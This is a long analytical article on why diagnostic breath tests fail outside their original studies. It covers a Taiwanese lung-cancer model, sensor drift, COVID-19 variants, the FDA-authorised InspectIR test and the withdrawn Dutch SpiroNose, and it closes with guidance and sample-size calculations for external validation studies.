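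Conditions were favourable for moving a model from one hospital to the other. Both belong to the same institution, and their staff already knew the device. Every participant fasted for four hours, then breathed into a system that discarded the first air and kept the air from deep in the lungs. An electronic nose with 14 metal-oxide sensors measured each sample. The software turned each sensor's readings into a 16 × 16 grid, and a convolutional neural network, a type of model often used for images, classified the 14 grids.

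The team trained the network on 118 of the Hsin-Chu participants and tested it on the other 50, split by date of recruitment. The AUC was 0.89, with a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 83%. In Taipei, the unchanged model had an AUC of 0.61, with a confidence interval of 0.47 to 0.76. It correctly classified 12 of the 28 people with cancer and 15 of the 35 without, which is worse than chance. When the team instead trained in Taipei and tested in Hsin-Chu, the AUC fell from 0.91 to 0.56.

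Even splitting the data by date did not reveal the failure, and testing on pooled data would probably have missed it too. Lee and colleagues point out that some studies pool patients from several hospitals and then divide them at random, so patients from every hospital appear in both the training and the test data.

The team also plotted the breathprints along the main directions in which they varied. The two hospitals formed separate groups, but within each hospital the breathprints of people with and without cancer were mixed together. The hospital therefore affected the readings more than the cancer did. A classifier can still find a weak sign of cancer within one hospital's group, but there is little reason to expect a rule fitted there to work on the other hospital's breathprints, which look so different.

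The study can't show what separated the hospitals, because several things changed together. The patients differed somewhat. Adenocarcinoma, a type of lung cancer, made up 78% of the cancers in Hsin-Chu and 54% in Taipei, and COPD was more than twice as common in the Taipei group as in the training group. But each hospital contributed both healthy people and people with various lung diseases, so a difference between patients is unlikely to have shifted the whole group, and the air or the sensors are more likely causes.

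### How far to trust the corrections

Lee and colleagues tried two kinds of correction. The first, data augmentation, adds altered copies of the training data so that the model learns to ignore the kinds of differences the copies contain. One method added random noise to each breathprint and shifted it in time. The other used a Fourier transform, which breaks a signal down into frequencies. Both methods doubled the training data. The second correction, fine-tuning, continued the network's training on ten samples from Taipei with known diagnoses. The team left those ten people out of the test.

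The counts in the table follow from the published percentages.

| Model tested in Taipei | AUC | People with cancer detected | People without cancer cleared |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 0.61 | 12 of 28 | 15 of 35 |
| Fine-tuning only | 0.83 | 18 of 23 | 18 of 30 |
| Augmentation only (Fourier) | 0.89 | 23 of 28 | 24 of 35 |
| Augmentation only (noise and shift) | 0.90 | 23 of 28 | 24 of 35 |
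| Either augmentation plus fine-tuning | 0.95 | 21 of 23 | 23 of 30 |

The gain from augmentation alone is the most useful result for a hospital that wants to install a finished model, because augmentation needs no diagnoses from local patients. Lee's team suggest that the augmented copies imitate the effects of humidity and background air, which would explain why they help. But random noise and a shift in time only crudely imitate a different hospital, so it is surprising that they recovered nearly all of the lost accuracy.

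The 0.95 is probably too high. The team compared at least seven versions of the model on the Taipei participants, including one fine-tuned on 20 samples, which did only marginally better than the one fine-tuned on ten. Choosing the best version can't explain a rise from 0.61 to 0.90, but it could easily add a few hundredths. The team also tested the fine-tuned versions on 53 people and the others on 63, so part of the difference between 0.90 and 0.95 may come from which ten people were removed.

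The patients were also easier to identify than those a clinic would want to find. Of the 23 people with cancer in the final test, 21 had stage III or IV disease. Seventeen of the 23 were already having treatment, and the model detected 16 of them. It detected five of the six untreated patients, which is compatible with a true sensitivity from about 36% to nearly 100%. If the model had partly learned to recognise cancer drugs, testing it at another hospital would not reveal this, because patients at both hospitals take such drugs.

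The results for the controls raise a similar doubt. In the final test, the model correctly classified all the healthy people as not having cancer, but only about 14 of the 21 people with other lung diseases, who are the people doctors most need to tell apart from cancer patients. Older smokers are the main candidates for lung cancer screening, but the model was less accurate in people over 65 than in younger people (76% against 89%), and in people who had ever smoked than in those who never had (77% against 87%).

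In the swapped experiment, the model trained in Taipei had an AUC of 0.84 in Hsin-Chu with augmentation and fine-tuning, with a sensitivity of 82% and a specificity of 79%. This result is more precise than the one from Taipei because the test included about 158 people, three times as many. But the model was trained on only about 44 people, which probably lowered its accuracy. The corrections seem to recover much of the lost accuracy, but a hospital planning to use them would be safer expecting an AUC of 0.84 than 0.95.

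### Correcting without diagnoses

Fine-tuning requires people with confirmed diagnoses, and in Taipei five of the ten had cancer. A small clinic might wait months for five new cases, and would have to wait again after replacing a sensor. Many methods of domain adaptation, which means fitting a model to a new setting, therefore use new samples without diagnoses. The simplest method shifts the new readings so that their average matches that of the training data.

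Matching the average reading at a new clinic to the average in the original study can do harm if the disease rate has also changed. Suppose readings average 0 in healthy people and 10 in ill people, with a standard deviation of 3 in each group, and the test is positive above 5. About 5% of healthy people then get a false alarm. If half the people in the original study were ill, the average reading was 5. At a clinic where one person in ten is ill, the average is 1, even if the sensor works as before. Software that matches the averages adds 4 to every reading, and about 37% of healthy people then get a false alarm.

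Samples without diagnoses can show that breathprints have changed, but not whether the sensors, the patients or the disease rate caused the change. A method for aligning the breathprints therefore has to assume one of these causes.

### Three years of sensor drift

Researchers often test drift corrections on a public data set of six pure gases: ammonia, acetaldehyde, acetone, ethylene, ethanol and toluene. This data set is separate from the wind-tunnel recordings that Dennler and colleagues examined. It contains 13,910 measurements that 16 sensors made over three years, divided by date into ten batches. Zhang and colleagues designed a neural network to resist drift without training on later data. They trained it on the first batch, from months 1 and 2, and tested it on the other nine.

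| Batch | Months | Measurements | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 3–10 | 1,244 | 90% |
| 3 | 11–13 | 1,586 | 84% |
| 4 | 14–15 | 161 | 78% |
| 5 | 16 | 197 | 76% |
| 6 | 17–20 | 2,300 | 74% |
| 7 | 21 | 3,613 | 62% |
| 8 | 22–23 | 294 | 75% |
| 9 | 24 and 30 | 470 | 61% |
| 10 | 36 | 3,600 | 51% |

By the third year, a model built to resist drift misclassified about half of the measurements. The sensors still carried information, because guessing would be right only about 17% of the time in the last batch, which has equal numbers of each gas. Drift and the changing mix of gases both contributed to the decline. Ammonia made up 43% of batch 2 but only 17% of batch 10. Accuracy is higher in a batch with more of the easily recognised gases, even if the sensors are no better, which may be why it rises again in batch 8.

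The network averaged 72% over the nine batches, compared with 64% for an uncorrected support vector machine, a standard classifier. Zhang and colleagues also combined the support vector machine with four established correction methods, and all four lowered its average, to between 36% and 60%. A hospital therefore can't assume that a corrected model is at least as good as the uncorrected one.

Retraining on newer data helped on the whole. When the team trained the network on each batch and tested it on the next, accuracy averaged 81%. But the network trained on batch 9 scored only 48% on batch 10, less than the network trained on batch 1, whose data were almost three years old. The network trained on batch 7 scored 66% on batch 10. Batch 7 has 3,613 measurements and batch 9 has 470, so a large older data set can be more useful than a small recent one.

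These were pure gases in a laboratory, and the researchers knew which gas the sensors were measuring. A breath test in a clinic has to detect a much fainter difference in a mixture of hundreds of compounds. The clinic may not learn for months whether a diagnosis was right, so drift could do more damage there before anyone noticed it.

### When the virus changes

A breath test can become inaccurate when the disease changes, even if its sensor is perfectly stable. Most COVID-19 breath tests measure compounds that the body releases in response to infection, so their results depend on how the virus affects people. Around the University of California, Davis, the Omicron variant rose from at most 20% of analysed infections to at least 98% in four weeks, between early December 2021 and early January 2022.

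In *Portable Breath-Based Volatile Organic Compound Monitoring for the Detection of COVID-19*, Sharma, Zang and colleagues (2023) at the University of Michigan used a portable gas chromatograph to analyse breath from 167 hospital patients. They chose four compounds that separated the infected patients of 2021 from patients without COVID-19. A model using these compounds detected 15 of 17 infections (88%) in test samples from 2021, but 32 of 53 (60%) in patients from 2022. The specificity was 95% in both cases because the team used the same samples from uninfected patients.

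The drop is less clear than it looks, because the 88% is doubtful. The 24 infected patients of 2021 gave 41 samples, and the team trained the model on one sample from each patient. The 17 test samples must therefore be repeat samples from patients in the training data, which is a form of leakage. Nobody tested the model on new patients from 2021, so some of the fall to 60% may be due to overfitting rather than Omicron.

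Sharma and colleagues then built a model for 2022, which provides better evidence. They chose four compounds again, using 25 infected patients, and the model detected 24 of the other 28 infected patients (86%), each of whom had given only one sample. So the infections of 2022 left a pattern in the breath, and the old compounds had captured it poorly. Only one compound, benzene, appears in both models. Koureas's team found that smokers' breath also contains more benzene, so even that link with COVID-19 may partly reflect who smoked.

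The team did not sequence the virus but inferred the variant from the date. Sharma and colleagues also mention vaccination, repeat infections and new drug treatments as changes that had occurred by 2022. Which of these changes altered the breath makes little difference to a breath test's accuracy, because they all arrived at about the same time and none were represented in the model's training data.

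A second study also found a difference between the two waves, but its evidence is weaker. McCartney, Borras and colleagues (2022), in *Predominant SARS-CoV-2 variant impacts accuracy when screening for infection*, analysed breath from 96 uninfected people, 12 infected during the Delta wave and 28 infected during the Omicron wave. They report an accuracy of 0.82 for a model of the Delta wave, 0.84 for a model of the Omicron wave and 0.73 for one model of both. In each case the accuracy is higher than both the sensitivity and the specificity. That is impossible if accuracy means the share of correct results, so the accuracy figures probably measure something else.

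The team had only 12 Delta cases, so in each round it trained the model on about eight infected people and tested it on the other four. It had also selected the 63 compounds using all the samples before the final rounds. Only four of the original 18 Delta patients had had any vaccine dose, compared with 91% of the uninfected people, so a Delta model could have detected a difference linked to vaccination. The Delta model also wrongly flagged two thirds of the uninfected people who had respiratory symptoms.

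In *Breath-based COVID tests impacted by emerging variants*, a post about the study, the researchers say their existing test began to lose accuracy as they added samples collected after January 2022, but they give no figures for the decline. They then built separate models for Delta and Omicron, which used 17 and 35 compounds respectively, with ten in common.

The two teams disagree about the remedy. McCartney's team did worse with a single model for both variants, whereas Sharma and colleagues found four compounds that detected 41 of 46 infections across both periods, with a specificity of 89%. A single model that covered the known variants would be easier to use, because nobody would have to know which variant a patient had. But neither study can show whether such a model would work on the next variant.

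### The breath test authorised in the United States

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) authorised its first COVID-19 breath test, made by the Texas company InspectIR, for emergency use on 14 April 2022. The device combines gas chromatography with mass spectrometry, tests for five compounds and gives a result in less than three minutes.

According to InspectIR, the main study included 2,409 people without symptoms in four states, and the test detected 93 of the 102 infections (91%) and correctly cleared 99.3% of the uninfected participants. The study ran from November 2020 to May 2021, and by the time the test was authorised, Omicron had replaced the variants that the infected participants had carried.

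The company had checked the test against Omicron in February 2022 on 12 people with symptoms. Eleven were infected, and the test detected ten of them. According to the package insert, these preliminary results raise no concerns. But a test that detected only 70% of Omicron infections would find at least ten out of 11 about one time in nine, so the check could rule out a collapse in sensitivity but not a substantial drop. Only one participant was uninfected, so the check gave almost no information about false positives.

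In its letter of authorisation, the FDA (2022) gave the company three months to complete further Omicron studies and required it to keep checking whether new mutations affected the test. The company also had to report any loss of performance immediately and get the FDA's permission before changing the product.

The device's daily check would not have revealed such a loss. Staff run a control sample containing compounds associated with the infection, and they must stop using the device if it fails to detect those compounds. This catches a faulty device, but if people infected with a new variant no longer exhaled the compounds, the device would still pass the check and miss those patients.

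InspectIR's test is the only COVID-19 breath test in the FDA's *In Vitro Diagnostics EUAs*, a list of authorisations with entries dated as late as December 2023. Its entry is still dated 14 April 2022, the day the FDA authorised the test. InspectIR was supposed to revise the package insert once the FDA had accepted its Omicron results. The unchanged date suggests that the company had not done so by December 2023, though it doesn't show why.

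The authorisation will end on 26 December 2026, along with the government's emergency declaration for COVID-19 tests, according to the FDA's *FAQs on Testing for SARS-CoV-2*. Rural Health Information Hub's *Public Inspection* (2026), a summary of the official notice, gives the same date. The decision covers all tests authorised under the declaration and is not a judgement on this one. As a result, the test's sensitivity to later variants may never become public.

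### An updated model is a new model

The smallest update to a model is to move its threshold. This needs the fewest patients because researchers estimate only one number from local data, but it can't help when the scores no longer rank ill people above well people. Refitting the weights, as in fine-tuning, or choosing new compounds can restore the ranking, but both involve many more choices, which makes it easier to overfit the local data.

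A model updated by any method needs to be tested on new data. The original model's accuracy is a poor guide to the updated model's, and the patients used for the update can't provide a fair test. Janssens and colleagues had only those patients on which to test their updated mesothelioma model.

Once researchers have chosen a repair using the data that revealed the original model's failure, those data are also no longer a fair test. To find out how good the Taiwanese model with an AUC of 0.95 is, someone would have to freeze it, including the changes made using the ten Taipei samples, and test it on people who came to the hospital later. That test would need far more than ten samples, even though ten may be enough to adjust a model.

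Requiring a new study after every update is a problem when conditions change quickly. Omicron became the dominant variant within a month, and a breath test under this rule would have spent much of that winter either out of use or out of date. Keeping the old model in use until the study is finished isn't safe either, since it may already have failed.

One way to reduce the delay is to test the updating procedure as well as each model it produces. Researchers could fix every step in advance, including how many local samples to use, how to choose them and how long to train the model. They could then repeat the procedure at several new hospitals and test each resulting model on later patients there. If the procedure worked at all of them, the next hospital could adopt it with more confidence and a smaller local study. That hospital would still need the study because the procedure could fail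 there even after succeeding elsewhere.

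## The Dutch COVID-19 breath test: from a successful validation study to withdrawal

In 2020 the Dutch government began preparing to screen people for COVID-19 with the SpiroNose, the electronic nose that later did well on lung cancer. The test passed an external validation at a second test centre, and the government leased 1,800 devices. When public health staff checked the test at three centres in 2021, it barely distinguished infected people from uninfected ones.

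The breath test was meant to spare people a swab. Software turned each breath into a score between 0 and 1. People who scored below 0.3 could go home with a negative result, and everyone else had a laboratory or rapid test. If the breath test missed an infection, an infectious person could therefore go home, while low specificity only meant that more people needed a swab.

### The validation study

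Researchers from Leiden University Medical Center, Amsterdam's public health service and Breathomix recruited adults who had come to public test centres for a swab. Each person gave a breath sample straight after the swab, before anyone knew who was infected. This avoided the usual comparison between very ill patients and healthy volunteers.

In August 2020 the team tested 1,808 people at one centre and randomly split them into two halves. In the first half, 35 of the 904 people were infected. The team kept five sensor values that differed between infected and uninfected people, combined them into a score, and set the threshold low enough to detect every infection. They then applied the model to the other half and to two later groups. *Ruling out SARS-CoV-2 infection using exhaled breath analysis by electronic nose*, Breathomix's summary of the study, gives the sensitivity as 98% to 100%.

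| Group | Infected / not infected | Infections missed | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Other half of the first group, August 2020 | 33 / 871 | 0 | 100% | 78% |
| Second Amsterdam centre, November 2020 | 230 / 1,718 | 1 | 99.6% | 80% or 84% |
| Contacts without symptoms, both centres, December 2020 | 50 / 704 | 1 | 98% | 78% or 82% |
| Three public test centres, 2021 | Not published | Four or more at two of the centres | 67–86% | 19–36% |

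The study gives two specificities for each of the later groups, and the predictive values it reports fit the lower ones. Whichever are correct, this was better evidence than most breath tests have, because the model and threshold came from the first 904 people and the second group came from another centre three months later. Patrick Bossuyt, a specialist in test evaluation who was not involved in the study, told the journal Science that the results were "quite stunning".

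But both centres were in Amsterdam, and the study team collected the breath samples themselves. They did so over five months when few respiratory viruses were circulating other than the coronavirus and rhinovirus, a common cause of colds. The score was also unrelated to the amount of virus in a person's swab. This left one less way to check that the device was detecting the infection, though the signal could still have been real, because the body's reaction to an infection need not follow the amount of virus.

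### Devices ordered ahead of the evidence

The health ministry, VWS, ordered 500 devices on 9 October 2020, according to internal emails in VWS's *Beslisnota Breathomix* (2021). The study's only data at that point were the August samples, which included 68 infected people from one centre. The team had used samples from about half of these people to build the model. The second centre's samples had not yet been collected.

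Breathomix applied in late November for an exemption from European certification, as an email in VWS's *ontheffing Breathomix* (2020) shows. On 11 January 2021 the Outbreak Management Team, the expert panel that advised the government on the pandemic, concluded that the test could be used for screening if its introduction was carefully monitored. *Uitrol Ademtest* (2021), an email from the same day, reports that 75 devices were calibrated and ready, all 500 would be ready by mid-February, and assembly of another 1,300 would then begin. The ministry ordered those 1,300 on 19 January.

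In *Aanhangsel van de Handelingen* (Van Haga and Kuipers, 2022), Ernst Kuipers, who became health minister in 2022, told the member of parliament Wybren van Haga that, because of the validation data, nobody had doubted the test's performance when the ministry ordered the devices. Those data could have included an external validation by the January order, but not by the October one. Even in January, nobody had yet measured the test's accuracy when ordinary staff used it at ordinary centres.

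The January order for 1,300 more devices is harder to defend than the October order for 500. In October the ministry faced a second wave of infections and a long wait for equipment, and 500 devices were a limited commitment. By January it could have compared the first 75 devices with swabs at a few centres before ordering more. Buying early in an emergency can still be sensible if the supplier is paid only for a product that works, but under both orders the ministry owed half the price when it ordered and half on delivery.

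The health inspectorate also relied on the study when it advised granting the exemption. In advice quoted in VWS's *Voorwaarden zoals nu in ontheffing* (2021), it said the instructions lacked adequate conditions on staff expertise, separate rooms and a controlled climate. It considered the risks acceptable only at the public test centres, which it believed had the necessary expertise and facilities because the validation had taken place there. But the study had used two centres with a research team present, and the rollout was meant to cover the country.

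The public health services (GGD) planned a small practical trial before the large rollout. An undated GGD slide lists aims concerning queues, barcodes, communication with staff and the right ratio of breath tests to swabs, but does not include measuring sensitivity again.

### The first missed infections

Amsterdam's health service and a centre in Venray, in the south-east of the country, began using the test in early 2021. In February, 25 people with negative breath tests turned out to be infected, and Amsterdam stopped using the test.

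A consultant at the firm IG&H went through the cases with the health services and Breathomix. The resulting email, *Ademtesten Analyse Venray & Amsterdam* (2021), covers 14 cases from Venray and 11 from Amsterdam, which together make the 25 that Science reported. The consultant attributed 11 of the Venray cases to faults in the testing:

- The air was unstable, possibly because of alcohol vapour.
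- Someone had fitted a filter during the measurement.
- People had not completed the breathing manoeuvre, or had stopped too early.
- A network failure on 5 February had spoiled a measurement of the room air, and with it every breath test that followed.

Three Venray cases remained unexplained, but the consultant saw no reason to investigate them because they were few compared with the number of tests. In Amsterdam, eight of the 11 people had taken the breath test and the swab on different dates, sometimes days apart. Of the other three cases, one involved unstable air, one was an inconclusive result that staff had recorded as negative, and one had a code that did not appear in the device's logs. The consultant concluded that Amsterdam had no false negatives.

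The delay between tests is a fair reason to exclude a case, since a person can become infected in the meantime. The other exclusions are much harder to justify. If an infected person breathes out incorrectly and the software still gives a negative result, they go home undiagnosed. In a test that ordinary staff will use on ordinary visitors, that is a false negative even if the person being tested or the staff made the mistake.

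The consultant also looked for faults only in the tests that had given wrong results. To show that unstable air caused missed infections, the consultant would have had to find it less often in tests that were right. According to the email, the pattern was very common in Amsterdam, so finding it in one missed case is little evidence that it caused the error.

The consultant was not neutral, because the work included supporting Breathomix. In a covering note to the ministry, the consultant objected to the health services' plan to give everyone both tests for two weeks at each new centre. The consultant called this a pseudo-scientific revalidation that would damage the credibility of the testing policy and put the company at unacceptable risk. Giving people both tests later revealed how badly the device was performing.

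Science reported that the ministry, the inspectorate, the health service and Breathomix agreed that the SpiroNose itself had not failed. They blamed user error for most of the cases and the delay between tests for the rest. The health service attributed the user errors to unclear instructions and too little help from the company. The exemption stayed in force.

Meanwhile, a commercial testing company, Lead Healthcare, used the device on staff at a Rotterdam port company and on workers preparing the Eurovision Song Contest. By May the company had done more than 30,000 tests, and Rianne de Vries of Breathomix put the false negative rate at about 0.1%. This figure means little without knowing how many of those people were infected and how many had a second test. Among people tested for admission to events in late August 2021, 0.2% were positive, so declaring everyone in such a group negative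 would be wrong for only 0.2% of them.

### The verification

In February, the ministry and the health services set up a national expert team, the Landelijk Expertteam Ademtest, because of the problems in Amsterdam and Venray (LCT, *Landelijk Expertteam Spironose Ademtest*, 2021). In March, the project team proposed restarting the test and aiming for the same accuracy as in the validation study. The expert team replied that this target was neither realistic nor necessary, because sensitivity would probably be lower in real use.

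The experts wanted a sensitivity of at least 95%, with 90% as the lower limit. They asked the centres to give everyone both a breath test and a PCR test until at least 100 infected people had been found. The breath test could miss no more than four of them. The rule was strict, because a test with a true sensitivity of exactly 95% would fail it more often than not. The experts also asked for a second site, because the results from Amsterdam and Venray had differed so much.

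The experts set a higher minimum sensitivity for the breath test than the 80% required of rapid antigen tests, for two reasons. First, people with an inconclusive breath test went on to a second test, which could also miss infections, so the two tests together would be less sensitive than the breath test alone. Second, the breath score was unrelated to the amount of virus, so the breath test could miss highly infectious people, whereas antigen tests mostly miss people with little virus.

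The restart was delayed while the ministry and Breathomix negotiated a contract for the devices already ordered. According to emails of 31 March and 1 April in VWS's files, the company would not continue the pilot until the ministry had signed. The two sides were still discussing how large the penalty for poor performance should be and who would have to prove that performance had been poor. A ministry lawyer who had first seen the papers the evening before listed a page of objections. One was that the company would not provide the bank guarantee normally required for an advance payment.

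The health services tried to fix the problems found in February. Slides from May 2021, GGD GHOR Nederland's *Inrichting medische verantwoordelijkheid ademtest*, describe an online course, an exam on recognising faulty breath curves, practical training and a certificate of competence. Each centre would have specially trained staff to supervise their colleagues. Anyone whose breath curve was poor would go on to a second test. The slides make Breathomix responsible for supplying data for error analysis, with the details still to be settled.

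The verification took place in Venray, Apeldoorn and Amsterdam. Landelijk Expertteam Ademtest's *Reactie op Conclusies verdiepende analyse* (2021), written on 5 July with data up to 29 June, reported that both sensitivity and specificity were clearly too low. At two centres the breath test had already missed four or more infections among a fairly small number of infected people. Results were similar at all three centres, and the experts saw no clear sign that the attempts to fix human and environmental factors had helped. They doubted that more testing would change the conclusion.

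The Outbreak Management Team published the measured ranges on 6 September in *Advies n.a.v. 125e OMT* (2021), a letter from RIVM, the national public health institute. Sensitivity was 67% to 86% and specificity was 19% to 36%. The team advised against using the test in its current form, either at the public centres or for admission to events. The letter gives the required sensitivity as 96% instead of 95%, perhaps because a test that misses four of 100 infected people has a measured sensitivity of 96%.

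These figures are close to what guessing would produce. A machine that ignored people's breath and sent a random 75% of them for a second test would have a sensitivity of 75% and a specificity of 25%, both within the measured ranges. The sensitivities are imprecise because few infected people took part. But specificity is measured on uninfected people, who make up most visitors to a test centre, so chance can't plausibly explain its fall from about 80% to 36% or less.

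In the week before the advice, 11.5% of tests at the public centres were positive, which would mean 115 infections per 1,000 visitors. With the accuracy measured at the second Amsterdam centre, the breath test would miss about one infection per 2,000 visitors, and about 700 of every 1,000 visitors would not need a swab. With the accuracy measured in the verification, it would miss 16 to 38 infections per 1,000 visitors and correctly clear only about 170 to 320.

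### Why the test failed

Sensitivity and specificity both fell, so the scores had lost most of their information about who was infected. As with the mesothelioma test, a badly placed threshold can't explain the result.

Operator error explains some of the cases in February, when staff recorded a wrong result or let people stop too early. It doesn't explain the verification results well, because staff had received more training and supervision by then, without any clear improvement. The training may not have been good enough, but a test that works only when researchers operate it isn't suitable for a national rollout.

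The evidence on air and internet connections is similar. The network in Venray did fail, and alcohol vapour is hard to avoid where everyone disinfects their hands. However, the RIVM letter reports that the panel's advisers had checked with the manufacturer whether conditions at the three centres were good enough, and that this did not materially change the interpretation of the results. A fault at one centre also can't explain similar results at three. Alcohol or humidity could have affected all three, and the published documents don't rule this out.

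Faulty or ageing sensors would fit the pattern well, because every location used the same type of device and the same software. The ministry's order also required hundreds of new devices, whose sensors may not have matched those used in the study. But no published test compared the study's devices with the new ones on the same breath, so this explanation has little direct evidence. SmartHealth (2022) quotes the head of what was apparently a different Dutch electronic-nose project, whose results became unreliable after a certain number of patients and could no longer be compared between locations. The project head suspected that a deposit had built up on the sensors. This makes a similar problem plausible in the SpiroNose but does not show that it occurred.

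The population and the virus had changed as well. By September 2021 the Delta variant caused nearly all Dutch infections, and 85% of adults had received at least one vaccine dose. A new variant could have lowered the test's sensitivity, but it can't explain why the test stopped clearing uninfected people. Vaccination or other respiratory viruses could have changed their breath. Vaccination is unlikely to explain the missed infections in February, though, because the Dutch campaign had begun only in January.

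The study's own figures may also have been too high. In September, one member of the government's steering group on rapid tests was convinced that the researchers had left out breath curves the software rejected, and that this explained much of the difference. According to the minutes of the Stuurgroep sneltesten en innovatie (2021), a member of the expert team who had worked on the study repeatedly denied this. The expert team could not agree on a further report.

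Rejected curves could explain only part of the failure. Suppose the test correctly clears 80% of the uninfected people whose curves it accepts, and everyone else goes on to a second test. For the overall specificity to fall to 19% to 36%, the software would have to reject 55% to 76% of all curves. Rejected curves would also raise the sensitivity, because infected people with rejected curves would go on to a second test and not be missed. The study left out only 83 of its 4,593 participants in total, so exclusions could hardly have changed its results unless the researchers had dropped other people before counting.

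The documents therefore support a cause shared by all three centres better than they support mistakes by local staff. They don't show whether that cause was the devices, the air, a change in the people tested or something about the original study. The raw sensor readings might show which it was. Researchers could check, for example, whether readings from uninfected people had shifted since 2020, and if so, whether the shift was the same on every device.

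### The dispute between the company and the state

Late on 1 July, before the Landelijk Expertteam Ademtest had reached its conclusion, Breathomix emailed the project leader to dispute parts of the verification analysis. The team acknowledged the email but did not consider it, because they based their advice on the reports and questions they had been given.

In his questions to the minister, Van Haga described a letter from the health inspectorate on the same subject. He said the inspectorate had found that Breathomix had too little chance to add its views to the reports and too little direct access to the experts. Kuipers replied that the letter concerned one incident during the verification, not the whole process, and that as far as he knew the company had always been able to examine the results and comment on them.

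The company had a reasonable complaint about procedure. A panel should read the manufacturer's objections before it recommends abandoning a test, if only because the manufacturer knows the device best. But nothing published suggests that a fairer hearing would have saved the test. The experts compared breath and PCR results from the same people and found a very large gap.

When Van Haga asked how many COVID-19 tests the SpiroNose had performed and how many infections it had missed, the minister, Kuipers, could not say. He said Breathomix held the data and had not supplied all of it despite repeated requests (Van Haga and Kuipers). This is the ministry's side of a dispute that was then before the courts. If the ministry is right, the government had leased 1,800 devices without securing the information it needed to judge them.

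The steering group agreed on 8 September to stop the rollout at the public centres, and the government told parliament on 14 September that the test was unsuitable. The government ended the contract, saying Breathomix had not met several obligations, including the agreed sensitivity. By February 2022 the state had paid about €25 million before tax, or nearly €14,000 per device, and Breathomix was suing for about €25 million more. The ministry said it had tried to reach a settlement first. No judgment or settlement seems to have been made public since.

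Breathomix's summary of the study still gives the sensitivity of 98% to 100% and does not mention the results from the three test centres. The company's *Legal Notice* states that the SpiroNose is currently intended for research and is not certified for diagnosis in Europe.

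## How to design an external validation that can expose these faults

The Dutch COVID-19 breath test passed at a second test centre, where the 95% confidence interval for its sensitivity was 98% to 100%, according to the Landelijk Expertteam Ademtest, but it did far worse in ordinary use. A confidence interval accounts for chance in who takes part but not for new devices, other staff or different air, so a large study can give a precise answer that holds only under its own conditions. To expose a fault, a validation study has to change whatever the fault depends on. Its organisers must also commit to not adjusting the model or the analysis once results arrive.

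### The procedure

1. State the use. Write down who will take the test, where, and what happens after a positive, a negative and a failed result. "Detecting COVID-19" is too vague. "Deciding which visitors to a public test centre can go home without a swab" also defines the intended-use population, the people on whom the test will be used.
2. Freeze the model. This covers the classifier, the threshold, the scaling constants, any drift correction and the rule for rejecting a poor breath sample. Someone outside the team should keep a copy and check afterwards that it still gives the same scores for a set of stored breathprints.
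3. Register the pass mark. Before the first person takes part, publish the minimum sensitivity and specificity, the number of people and the planned analysis.
4. Choose sites, devices and operators that played no part in development. The devices should be ordinary production models, and the operators should have the training that ordinary staff will get.
5. Enrol consecutive patients. Invite everyone who fits the stated use, in order of arrival, and record who declines. Otherwise staff can drift towards clear cases and easy volunteers.
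6. Blind the testers. The people who run the device should not know the diagnosis, and those who make the diagnosis should not know the breath result. Blinding matters most where judgement affects a reading, as when an expert picks out peaks by hand.
7. Count every measurement, including failed and inconclusive ones.
8. Report the results for each site as well as overall.

### Sites, staff and devices

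The type of hospital can change a model's accuracy even when the entry criteria are the same. *There is no such thing as a validated prediction model* (Van Calster, Steyerberg and colleagues, 2023) describes a test of several ovarian cancer models at 17 centres in seven countries. At specialist cancer centres, 26% of the patients had a malignant tumour, compared with 10% elsewhere, and every model had a higher AUC at the specialist centres. A study that recruits only at university hospitals may therefore overestimate the accuracy of a test meant for local clinics.

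Staff also collect data differently. In another ovarian study, with 40 clinicians at 19 hospitals, differences between clinicians accounted for about 20% of the variation in whether the records showed a patient using hormone therapy. Some clinicians had asked more thoroughly than others, and they disagreed about what counted as hormone therapy. Coaching a patient through a breathing manoeuvre probably allows at least as much variation.

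The right standard for taking measurements in an external validation is the care that staff will take in practice, even if expert research staff could measure more strictly. Van Calster and colleagues warn that a model can do worse if researchers measure more strictly during validation than during development.

If each site has its own device, a poor result at one site could come from the sensors, the air or the patients. Organisers can help separate these causes by swapping devices between sites halfway through. If the error moves with the device, its sensors are probably the cause; otherwise, the cause is probably something at the site. Some participants can also give breath samples to two devices in a row. Room-air samples from every site are cheap to add and allow a negative-control test.

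### Counting failed measurements

How to count a failed measurement depends on what happens to the person next. Suppose 100 ill people take a test, ten measurements fail, and the test detects 85 of the other 90. Leaving out the failures gives a sensitivity of 94%. If people with a failed measurement go home undiagnosed, the sensitivity is really 85%.

If they go on to a second test instead, only five of the 100 go home with a false negative result. Failures among healthy people should then count against the specificity, because each one leads to an unnecessary second test. The Dutch expert team wanted separate figures for failed analyses, analyses that nobody could assess and analyses with too much alcohol in the air. These figures let readers recalculate the result for a different use.

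### Setting the pass mark

The pass mark should depend on how much harm the test's errors would do. If 4% of visitors are infected, a test with 95% sensitivity misses two infections per 1,000 visitors, and one with 90% sensitivity misses four. Whether four is acceptable depends on what those four people do next. Researchers often use a fixed rule instead, such as calling a model valid if its AUC exceeds 0.7 or 0.8, but Van Calster and colleagues say that such rules have no scientific basis.

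According to *A Seamless Design for the Combination of a Case–Control and a Cohort*, a paper on trial statistics, sensitivity and specificity should each exceed a separate minimum. Otherwise a test could pass by calling nearly everyone positive. The Dutch expert team set a minimum only for sensitivity. They recognised that too many inconclusive results would make the breath test inefficient, but said they lacked the information to set a limit on them. A test could therefore have met their target and still sent most healthy visitors for a swab.

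The lower end of the confidence interval should be above the minimum, not just the estimate. *Targeted test evaluation* discusses a study of rules for diagnosing streptococcal infection, which set a minimum of 85% for both sensitivity and specificity. One rule's estimates were above 85%, but its confidence intervals extended below that, so the researchers judged it insufficient. They had not calculated a sample size in advance. If they had expected a true sensitivity of 92%, they would have needed 179 infected people.

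### How many people the study needs

The usual exact interval for a proportion is the Clopper–Pearson interval, which *An Elaboration on Sample Size Planning* uses for its tables. Suppose a test misses m of n infected people. The lower bound L of the 95% interval is the sensitivity at which m or fewer misses would have a probability of only 2.5%:

Σ (from i = 0 to m) C(n, i) × (1 − L)^i × L^(n − i) = 0.025

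Here C(n, i) is the number of ways to choose i people from n. With no misses, only the first term is left:

L^n = 0.025, so L = 0.025^(1/n) and n = ln 0.025 / ln L

The Dutch breath test found all 33 infections in its first test on people held back from training. The 95% confidence interval for its sensitivity has a lower limit of 0.025^(1/33), or 0.894, so the result was compatible with a true sensitivity of about 89%. To raise that limit to 95%, a study would need 72 infected people and no misses (ln 0.025 / ln 0.95 = 71.9). If 4% of participants are infected, that requires about 1,800 people.

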